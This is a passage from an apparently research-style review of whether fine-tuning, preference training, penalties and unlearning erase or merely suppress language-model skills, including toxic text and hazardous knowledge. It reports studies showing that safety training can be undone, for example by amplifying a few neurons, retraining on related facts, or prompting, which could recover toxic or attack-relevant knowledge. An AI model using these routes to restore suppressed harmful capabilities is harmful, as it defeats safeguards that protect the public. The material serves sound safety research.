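It is less certain that noise caused the loss here, because Luo and colleagues report the learning-rate test only for the artificial language. Weight decay cannot explain the loss, since it would have needed about 170,000 steps to have a large effect and the results were similar without it. But training on English might also systematically weaken the model's French, for example by repurposing weights that the two languages share.

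The results also held when the model kept French and lost English, and when Turkish, whose grammar is much less like English, replaced French. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models built for programming on code that used only one style of indentation or only one way of inserting values into text. They found a similar delay only in some cases, so the delay may not be a general feature of large models.

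None of these experiments used an explicit penalty or reinforcement learning, and most narrowed the training data without adding anything that contradicted the old material. In another test, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new ones. The model lost its ability to use that level and those above it, and had to rebuild the ability step by step. They caution that this does not show whether the old representations had completely disappeared.

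### The wrapper

Earlier work by Jain and colleagues (2023) supported the idea that fine-tuning leaves old skills mostly intact. They proposed that fine-tuning often adds a thin layer of processing, which they call a wrapper, on top of a skill. In their main example, a model that could count the letter *a* learned to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every text contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one.

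Removing a few neurons could undo this change, as described earlier in the discussion of tests on internal activity. Jain and colleagues found further evidence in networks whose counting method they knew exactly. They used Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into the weights of a network, to build a counter for the letter *a*. The counter used attention to select which tokens to take information from, and it originally selected the *a*'s. After they fine-tuned it to count *b*'s at a low learning rate, it still selected the *a*'s.

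A change in the prompt could also bring the old skill back. Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with three different markers meaning "count". The first marker appeared with several letters, and the other two appeared only with *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*'s using the first marker. The model could no longer count *a*'s with that marker, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the others if *b* had been common in pretraining. Even with the first marker, a probe could find the number of *a*'s in the middle layers.

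Some results in the paper do not fit the wrapper description. The Tracr counter stopped concentrating on the *a*'s when the learning rate was higher and the data had no shortcut that let it avoid counting *b*'s. In models that had learned to count from examples, probes found less information about the old count when both the learning rate was higher and the new letter had been rare in pretraining, so the model had more to learn during fine-tuning.

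Luo and colleagues' results may explain the effect of the learning rate. Jain and colleagues used two rates with the trained models, one ten times the other. If noise was eroding the old skill, it would have done so 100 times faster at the higher rate. Fine-tuning lasted 10,000 steps, which might have been long enough for noticeable damage at the higher rate but not at the lower one. However, Jain and colleagues did not run the training long enough, or at enough rates, to test this.

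### How preference training reduces toxic text

Preference training is closer to a penalty, because it lowers the probability of a rejected answer. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small, older language model, write less toxic text. They trained it to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

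Lee and colleagues found neurons that made insults and swear words more likely. Each of these neurons has two sets of weights. One determines what activates the neuron, and the other determines what it adds to the network's running total when it is active. DPO hardly changed either set, so an active neuron would have promoted toxic words as strongly as before. But the neurons were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the running total away from the patterns that activated them.

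To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues chose seven of these neurons, out of about 98,000 in the model, and multiplied the weights that activate them by ten. Without further training or any loss of fluency, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. The model had therefore kept what it needed to write toxic text. But multiplying weights by ten is a strong intervention, so the result shows that these neurons can still produce toxic text, not that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by making them less active.

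Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that changes in the neurons most closely linked to toxicity do not fully explain DPO's effect. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set the 256 neurons most closely linked to toxicity to their average activity after DPO and left every other neuron alone. If those neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO. The table gives the average toxicity scores, which are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues because they come from a different classifier.

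| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | All helpful changes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons accounted for about 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and only 2% to 3% in the other two models. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved the model away from toxic text, either because neurons that promote it became less active or neurons that counteract it became more active. The others moved the model towards toxic text, and the overall effect was the difference between the two groups.

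The last column shows the scores when Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts that reduced toxicity. This worked better than DPO in two models and slightly worse in the other two. The better results are not surprising, since this method left out all the shifts that increased toxicity. The results still show that small, widespread changes in activity can explain nearly all of DPO's effect.

This correction changes the account of where the suppression happens, but the original mechanisms still seem to survive, since what each neuron adds when active was almost the same before and after DPO in all four models. The correction does cast doubt on how easily someone could reverse the training in larger models. In Llama and Gemma, the neurons most closely linked to toxicity accounted for so little of the suppression that amplifying seven of them might not have the same effect as in GPT-2.

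Widely distributed changes also differ from a wrapper that a few neurons can account for. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be because DPO discourages large departures from a reference model, while the fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues studied did not. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also trained on only about 6,000 pairs of answers, so the survival of the toxic neurons is weak evidence about what a much longer run would do.

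### Whether an unused skill decays

The third premise of the argument for loss was that the machinery behind a skill decays once it no longer contributes to reward. Evidence from long fine-tuning suggests that it can, because noise, weight decay or conflicting new learning damages the machinery and training no longer repairs it.

If so, occasional practice should help preserve a skill. Jain and colleagues mixed some of the old counting task into the fine-tuning data, varying its share between 50% and 0.1%, and found that performance on the task fell more when the share was smaller. This fits the explanation, although the experiment measured only what the models did and not everything they could still do.

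The number of training steps it takes for a suppressed skill to be lost varies between models. The bilingual model lost much of its French between 100 and 1,000 steps, while the model of the artificial language kept its deleted rules for far longer. With a strong enough pull towards its original weights, it kept them for the whole run. Estimating this number for another model would require knowing at least its learning rate, its weight decay and what else it was learning.

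These results may not apply directly to penalties. Once an on-policy penalty has faded, noise from training on other tasks could erode the unused skill, much as it did in the artificial language of Luo and colleagues. A penalty on stored examples does not fade, and its steady push could damage a skill much sooner than noise would.

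## When a penalty damages skills it was not aimed at

A network's weights serve many skills, so a penalty on one behaviour can affect skills that the trainer meant to leave alone. The effect on those skills depends largely on whether the rest of training still uses them.

Suppose a developer penalises a language model for writing malware. Writing malware takes ordinary programming skill, and if the developer also rewards the model for fixing bugs and building websites, those rewards will tend to repair any damage to that skill. But few permitted tasks require knowing how to hide a program from antivirus software, so once the model stops writing malware, little in its training corrects errors that other updates introduce into that knowledge. The deleted rules in Luo and colleagues' artificial language eroded slowly for the same reason.

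The model may also stop helping people defend their computers. A request to test a company's own network for weaknesses looks much like a request to break into someone else's. If the model represents both in nearly the same way, a penalty on helping with the break-in also makes it less likely to help with the test. Che and colleagues saw this kind of spread when penalties for hard factual questions stopped a model from answering easy ones. The model can then stop using its defensive skill even though nobody penalised it. Unless the developer rewards that skill separately, it too loses the training that would have maintained it.

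### Distance from the original model

Most of the evidence on damage to other skills comes from training a model on a new task and retesting it on old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning this way. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then retested it on old tasks including general knowledge, common sense and programming. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can, then retested it on old tasks such as opening and closing drawers. They did dozens of runs with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

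With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the models improved at the new one. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by getting worse at the old ones. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in scores on the old tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting. The best they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers on the new task:

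KL = Σ<sub>y</sub> π<sub>0</sub>(y) log(π<sub>0</sub>(y) / π(y)),

where π<sub>0</sub>(y) is the original model's probability for answer *y* and π(y) is the fine-tuned model's. The result is then averaged over the prompts.

For example, a model might give three answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where only the last answer is wrong. One kind of training cuts the wrong answer to 0.01 and divides the rest between the other two in their old proportions, which gives about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. A second kind teaches the model to give the second answer almost every time, which gives 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both models are now right 99% of the time, but the divergence is about 0.43 after the first kind of training and 2.20 after the second kind.

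To test the prediction, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for curves based on the size of the weight changes. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

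They also worked out which labels would make the small network perfectly accurate while changing it as little as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answers it leads the model to give, and other methods can have the same advantage.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared four methods of training the language model on the chemistry questions. The methods differed in whether they penalised wrong answers and in where the answers came from.

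| | Answers the model had just produced | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Little forgetting | Much forgetting |
| Rewards and penalties | Little forgetting | Much forgetting |

Penalties made little difference in either column. The source of the answers mattered far more, which fits the earlier calculation that an on-policy penalty fades as the behaviour disappears, while a penalty on stored examples continues to change the model. For the stored penalties, Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers in much the same way as DPO. They had tried only lowering the probability of stored wrong answers, but the training was unstable.

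This is reassuring about penalties for mistakes when training also rewards right answers. But penalizing something a model does in most of its answers might require moving it much further from the original model, and the same law would then predict more forgetting.

### Stale answers and fresh ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with models from two families, the largest with 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average loss of accuracy on tasks outside the training, including mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved.

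| Trained on | Method | Gain on that task | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | Supervised fine-tuning | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| | REINFORCE | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| | GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | Supervised fine-tuning | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| | REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |

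REINFORCE is an older form of reinforcement learning. Here right answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, so REINFORCE, unlike GRPO, never directly lowered the probability of a wrong answer. GRPO caused no more forgetting than REINFORCE on two of the three tasks, and only 0.3 points more on the third, Countdown.

Chen and colleagues also removed the safeguard that discourages large departures from the original model. Removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions, so it does not explain most of the retention of skills.

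To limit forgetting, the model has to train on answers it wrote fairly recently. A Llama model with 1 billion weights lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned general knowledge from correct answers it had written before training began, compared with 0.3 points when it learned with GRPO. Qwen models forgot little or nothing during supervised fine-tuning if they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without sampling new answers at every step.

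Chen and colleagues are less convinced that divergence from the original model determines forgetting. Across their runs on two small models, the correlation between divergence and the drop in scores on other tasks was only 0.52. In the general-knowledge runs with the small Llama model, training on a larger model's answers produced a divergence of 48.4 and a drop of 28.9 points. Training on the small model's own old answers produced less divergence (39.3) but a larger drop (34.6 points). Divergence still separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning in these results, but it does not reliably predict which supervised runs forget more.

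Their simulations also show a limit to the protection. They represented a model's outputs as two bell curves, one for its old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new-task curve to its target and left the old one almost unchanged. When they placed the target further away, the old curve began to degrade too. A penalty that requires a drastic change in behaviour could therefore damage old knowledge even if it is on-policy.

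### What reinforcement learning can restore

Reinforcement learning can also restore some of what supervised fine-tuning has taken away. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) taught models a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test of wider ability they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so a model should have coped if it had learned arithmetic rather than the habits of the training game.

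During supervised fine-tuning, accuracy under the changed rule rose early and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered part of the loss, but generally did not raise accuracy above the early peak. It also worked only when it started from a middle stretch of the supervised training, when the model was already right about 40% to 80% of the time under the training rule. Outside that range, Jin and colleagues argue, the scores are too lopsided to guide learning. GRPO has a similar problem when all of a model's answers get the same score.

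The same researchers found a similar pattern in a broader test. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives its scores on tests outside that training, starting with the saved copy with the best average score.

| Test | Best copy during supervised fine-tuning | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
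|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Following instructions | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |

The model's average score recovered about 85% of its loss, partly because some scores, such as the one for broad knowledge, rose above their earlier level and offset skills that did not return. The model recovered almost none of its lost ability to follow instructions. A smaller model, with 3 billion weights, regained only about a third of its average loss.

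Where a score did recover, much of the skill had probably survived, because mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it from scratch. Instruction following did not recover, which is harder to interpret. The skill may have degraded, or the mathematics training may not have required it.

Jin and colleagues also examined the weight matrices, the grids of numbers that transform a network's activity from one layer to the next. Each matrix stretches its input by certain amounts along certain directions. The amounts stayed almost constant, while the directions turned as the models lost and regained ability. This could mean that training mostly redirected computations the models could already do, although the reported link between the turning and ability is a correlation.

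### Losses that a prompt can reverse

Some apparent damage to other skills is a change in how a model interprets a request. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave people's everyday requests to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4 and measured how often Llama's answer won. Llama won 41.6% of the time before supervised fine-tuning on Countdown puzzles and 0.0% after. A model is unlikely to lose all ability to converse in two passes through 10,000 puzzles. Llama may have been treating every request as a puzzle, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

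In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that a model first infers which sort of task it faces, and that fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. They recovered part of a lost skill by making the request look less like that data. For instance, if a developer fine-tuned a model only in English, an evaluator might try the same task in another language. If such a prompt works, it shows that the skill survived, because the prompt doesn't explain how to do the task.

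Lost variety can also return. Preference training often makes a model's answers more alike, partly because of the people who supply the preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that these people tend to favour conventional answers, even when choosing between equally correct responses. A model that learns their preferences perfectly will therefore still learn to be conventional. Supervised fine-tuning has no such consistent bias, and the same paper found that it could make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

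In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced verbalised sampling, a way to get the variety back without further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked for a single joke tends to give its most likely one, but a request for five makes it produce others too, so it must already have been able to write them.

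Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalised sampling with asking a model to list all the answers it could. On questions with many acceptable answers, the original verbalised-sampling prompt raised GPT-4o's coverage from 76% to 78% when the model could list up to 100 answers. With the instructions in another part of the prompt, asking for probabilities lowered coverage from 93% to 87%. Either prompt can show whether the variety survives, because both draw out answers that repeated single requests would rarely produce.

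Penalties for wrong answers can also hide knowledge by giving a model reason not to answer. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains, as in the earlier example, a model that is 80% sure of an answer does better to decline. Over 100 such questions it would withhold about 80 right answers, and a test that counted only right answers would give it a score of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state in the prompt how confident a model must be before it answers. An evaluator could then lower the stated threshold and see whether the missing answers appear. This works only if the model adjusts to the threshold, and Che and colleagues had to force their silent model to answer.

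### Reasoning lost after safety training

No one has reported such a quick fix for other losses. Developers have long known that training a model to follow people's preferences can lower its scores on other tasks, an effect they call the alignment tax. In 2025, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported a similar "safety tax" in models that reason at length before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples made the models refuse more harmful requests but lowered their accuracy on reasoning tests. Examples with short refusals lowered accuracy more than examples that included step-by-step reasoning.

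The difference between the two kinds of example suggests that this loss might be less serious than it looks. A model that practises short refusals may learn to reason briefly about everything, and would then do badly on hard problems that it could still solve with more thought. Making it reason for longer, or retraining it briefly on ordinary problems, would help distinguish this from real damage. Users get worse answers in either case. The result also comes from training on stored examples with no explicit penalty, the kind of training that caused the most forgetting in the comparisons above, so on-policy penalties for harmful answers might cause a smaller loss.

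### Situations that an agent stops visiting

A penalty can also change what an agent gets to practise. If a penalty makes a chess network stop castling, the network will rarely reach positions in which its own king has castled. It then gets little training in how to play those positions, although the penalty was not aimed at that skill.

In 2024, Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning can damage skills an agent already has. Often the agent needs those skills only late in a task, and at the start of training it fails before it gets that far. Updates from the early part of the task then change weights that the later skills also use. By the time the agent gets far enough to use those skills, it has become much worse at them. In NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, methods that protected the earlier knowledge during training raised the best neural network score with one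 standard character from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000.

Wołczyk and colleagues' agents forgot under reinforcement learning, whereas the robot model in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment kept its ability to open and close drawers while it trained only on picking up a can. The two results may be compatible. The agents had to learn long stretches of behaviour that they could not yet manage, which probably took them much further from where they started than the robot model, which had to improve at one short task. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' simulation, in which reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the target moved away, but nobody has tested it on the agents.

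A developer who wants to penalise one move without losing the skills needed after it could start some training games from positions where the move has already happened. The network would then keep practising those positions without getting a reward for the move itself.

### How large a penalty is too large

Penalties can be so large compared with rewards that a model mainly learns to avoid them. Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe this in *RLNVR*, where they trained a small language model (half a billion weights) to write social media posts about news articles. Rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. Copying the prompt, repeating phrases, writing posts that were too alike, and other faults each carried a penalty of 0.1 to 0.3, and one post could incur several.

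The model began to copy its prompts, and later the general instructions included with every prompt, even though copying was penalised. Krishnan and Evans concluded that any original post risked several penalties at once, so copying a familiar text was safer. They cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend keeping the largest possible combined penalty below half of a typical reward.

The evidence for that rule is weak. Krishnan and Evans changed the wording of the instructions as well as the penalties, and did not run a controlled comparison. They also give 0.85 as both the total that caused the trouble and the total after the cut, so it is impossible to tell from their account what total is too high.

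Their first long run had failed in another way. After about 100 steps, all eight of the model's posts for an article were identical, a bare title and link. The posts therefore received identical scores, so the training could not correct the habit. Later, after a model's posts had become formulaic, 15 steps of a different kind of training, on articles chosen to be challenging, brought back specific details. This quick recovery suggests that the model had kept the ability, but it is only one example.

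A large penalty does not always narrow what a model writes. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. Valid diagrams scored between 0 and 1 for obeying the rules of the notation, being easy to read and matching the description. Invalid diagrams scored −1 in some runs and 0 in others.

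| Qwen 2.5 14B | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Valid diagrams, out of 105 | 101 | 104 |
| Obeying the rules | 0.888 | 0.750 |
| Ease of reading | 0.923 | 0.964 |
| Matching the description | 0.567 | 0.547 |

Without the penalty, Qwen produced nearly the same simple structure for every description, however complicated the procedure was. Its scores for following the rules had a standard deviation of 0.002. The structure was easy to read and almost always valid, but it broke about a quarter of the rules. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the penalty had no significant effect.

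Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty preserved variety because different descriptions need different structures to produce a valid diagram. But the single structure was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, which is evidence against this explanation. They also attribute the lack of effect in Llama to the model rarely producing invalid diagrams after supervised fine-tuning, but only 36 of its 105 diagrams were valid at that stage.

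Another possible explanation is the scoring formula. The training compared four diagrams at a time and calculated relative scores as GRPO does, by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. If three valid diagrams score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and an invalid one scores 0, the relative scores of the best and worst valid diagrams differ by about 0.27. If the invalid one scores −1 instead, the standard deviation more than doubles and the difference shrinks to about 0.12, while the invalid diagram's own relative score stays at about −1.7. The penalty would therefore have weakened the reward for producing the best valid diagram rather than another valid one, which would have slowed the model's convergence on one high-scoring template. Rombach and colleagues did not test this, and it would not by itself explain why Llama behaved differently.

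Chance may also have played a part. Two of Rombach and colleagues' reward schemes were mathematically identical, yet Llama's average score for obeying the rules was 0.869 with one and 0.926 with the other. Qwen's fall from 0.888 to 0.750 is more than twice that difference. Its score also fell without the penalty, from 0.875 to 0.784, when training began from a version with no supervised fine-tuning on diagrams, so the effect in Qwen is probably real. Rombach and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt or a little retraining would bring back more complicated diagrams, so it is unknown whether the model could still draw them.

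## Training that is meant to erase a capability

A developer who penalises a model for writing malware is usually satisfied once it stops. Unlearning researchers also want the model to end up as if it had never learned the material. They can choose examples of exactly the knowledge they want removed and keep training against them long after the model's answers have changed. Some methods also change the model's internal representations directly. If knowledge survives this treatment, a milder penalty is unlikely to erase a skill while leaving everything else intact.

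That argument covers only selective loss. A crude penalty might ruin the whole model, including the skill, and long training on other material can erode a skill without targeting it, as happened to the bilingual model's French. Unlearning runs also tend to be short. In a common test described below, forgetting a tenth of the material takes about 125 updates, so the results are weak evidence about what thousands more would do.

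### Gradient ascent and why it can wreck a model

Ordinary training makes the next token of a text more likely by lowering a loss, −log π(y | x), where *y* is the token and *x* is the text before it. Gradient ascent raises this loss on text the model should forget. The trainer takes a stored sentence, such as "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948", calculates the probability the model gives to each token, changes the weights to lower those probabilities, and repeats the process. This is the penalty on stored examples described earlier, whose gradient grows as the example becomes less likely.

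Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why gradient ascent can destroy a model. The ordinary loss cannot go below zero, which it reaches when the model is certain of the right token. Gradient ascent reverses this loss, and the reversed loss has no lower limit because the logarithm of a probability can keep falling. Training still pushes a token's probability down with almost full force after it has dropped to one in a thousand, or even one in a billion. In a simplified classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. Other skills depend on the same weights, so they fail too, and the language models in the experiments ended up writing gibberish.

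A model that produces gibberish about a subject also behaves differently from one that never learned about it, which usually gives a fluent wrong answer. The researchers used TOFU, a test built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on all the authors, trained it to forget some of them, and compared it with a model that had never learned about those authors. When the task was to forget two authors, gradient ascent brought the model's behavior closest to that of the comparison model after six updates, then moved it rapidly away. The best moment to stop varied from case to case, with no pattern that would let a trainer predict it.

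Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, blame the collapse on penalising every token alike. In the example above, the penalty falls not only on "1948" but also on "was" and "in", which the model needs everywhere. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried penalising only the date and found no significant difference. However, their version of gradient ascent also trained the model on text it was supposed to keep, which may already have protected the common words.

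Adding such text is now common, and combining it with gradient ascent is called gradient difference. This slows the damage, but the model still collapsed in the TOFU experiments.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, puts a limit on the push. It is DPO with only a rejected answer and no chosen one. For an answer with probability π under the current model and π<sub>ref</sub> under the original, the loss is

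(2/β) log(1 + (π / π<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>β</sup>),

where β is a constant. As π falls towards zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. Differentiating it gives the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π<sup>β</sup> / (π<sup>β</sup> + π<sub>ref</sub><sup>β</sup>).

At the start, π equals π<sub>ref</sub> and *W* is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent push equally hard. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability of the answer has fallen by 50, *W* is about 0.013, and NPO's push is about 75 times weaker than that of gradient ascent. If β is very close to zero, *W* stays close to 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

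In the simplified setting, the distance from the original weights now grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. As a rough illustration, going from 10 steps to 1,000 makes a distance proportional to the number of steps, *t*, 100 times as large, but one proportional to log(*t* + 1) not quite three times as large. In practice, when the task was to forget 20 of the 200 authors, NPO combined with training on the other authors was the only method that gave answers like those of the model never trained on those 20 and stayed useful for other questions.

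These tests covered only the models' answers, and nobody retrained the models to see whether the unwanted knowledge came back. NPO gives an answer less weight as it becomes less probable, so it eventually almost stops changing the model, however much of the mechanism behind the answer remains. This protects the rest of the model, but it could also protect the unwanted knowledge.

### Scrambling representations

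Another method ignores the output and works on the network's internal activity. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, in 2024. They published it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for knowledge useful in attacks. The trainer picks a layer of the network and a random direction *u*, then adjusts the weights to reduce

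‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(keep) − h<sub>0</sub>(keep)‖².

Here *h* is the activity at that layer, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the activity of the original model, and *c* and α are constants. The first term drives the activity for hazardous text towards the same meaningless pattern. The second aims to keep the activity for harmless text unchanged. Both terms have a minimum of zero, so the training does not diverge as gradient ascent does.

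When someone asks an RMU model about the hazardous material, its later layers receive noise and cannot produce the answer. But the training loss would be just as low if the weights that store the answer were unchanged. According to Deeb and Roger, probes find little of the hazardous knowledge in RMU models, yet others have extracted it through conversation alone.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

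Deeb and Roger proposed a strict definition of removal, under which unlearning has removed a fact only if the weights afterwards contain no information about it. For example, a model trained on the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 has slightly different weights than it would have had if the year were 1949. If unlearning has removed the date, it is impossible to tell from the weights which year was right.

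Nobody can check directly whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, so researchers used a test that resembles Hinton and Plaut's 1987 experiment. They chose facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining answers, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing.

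One study tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers) and limited each to a small loss of accuracy on other material. It measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with every method.

Most of the knowledge had survived, but the ratio somewhat overstates how much, because guessing earns 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would still get a ratio of 31%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is 82% of the original model's margin over guessing.

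The results differed for one set of facts, the random birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then tried to make it unlearn. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the ratio for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of the birth years, the models unlearned with the other two methods did about as well as the one that had never seen them, so by this test those methods erased the facts.

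Gradient difference, which penalises stored examples, can remove something a model learned recently and briefly, but it failed on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse, though they had only one set of facts taught this way. Researchers who removed a habit of following misleading cues had also implanted it by fine-tuning, so their success may be weak evidence about skills from pretraining.

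The test can miss hidden facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not restore the others. To try the test on a difficult case, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on birthdays the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays soon raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

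This evidence concerns facts. Deeb and Roger point out that their method would not work for a skill such as programming, which would instead require comparison with a control model that was never trained on it.

### Forgetting in one language

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, also worked with facts from fine-tuning, but used a milder method close to ordinary preference training. They translated the TOFU questions into four more languages and used DPO to make models prefer "I don't know" to the right answer.

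A version of the Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 on them in English. Unlearning the facts in English cut that score to 3, but unlearning them in German cut it only to 76. Unlearning in English sometimes had a larger effect on other languages. For example, it cut the Turkish score of a model that had learned the facts in Turkish from 99 to 44.

Xiang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers, which represent meaning in a form the languages share, had hardly changed. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn meaning into words. The researchers then shifted the unlearned model's activity back along a single direction, calculated from the difference between the original and unlearned models. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, a model from Google.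 The shift contains far too little information to supply the answers to individual questions, so the answers were probably still in the weights. It is unclear whether Qwen had lost the other half or whether a shift along one direction was not enough to recover it.

### Why unrelated training can bring knowledge back

Retraining on material unrelated to the forgotten knowledge can also restore it. In *BLUR*, meaningless filler text had this effect slightly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied the reason in two-layer networks small enough to read, each trained on a logical formula. In a typical case, there are 16 on/off inputs in four groups of four, and the network must output yes if all the inputs in at least one group are on. After training, the first layer's weights show the groups, so a researcher can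 see whether the network still encodes a group that it no longer outputs yes for.

Kodama and colleagues erased one group while keeping the others working. They tried gradient ascent and, separately, a method that trains a copy of the network further on the unwanted group, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Neither method changed the encoding much. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern of weights and 1 means an unrelated one, the distance from the original was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after subtraction.

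Kodama and colleagues then retrained the networks only on the other groups. Within 60 passes through the data, the network again recognised the missing group in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after subtraction. Random drift might have been enough to undo such small changes, so they compared the direction the weights moved during retraining with the path they had taken during erasure. On average, between 96% and 100% of the movement lay along that path. Random movement would have averaged about 42% for a group of four inputs.

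The measure does not show whether the weights were moving back along the path or further out, but the return of the missing group suggests they were moving back. A likely reason is that the groups share neurons, so erasing one group slightly disturbs the others, and training that repairs the others also restores the shared weights. The networks are tiny, though, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether large models behave the same way.

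### Six unlearned models and a course in arithmetic

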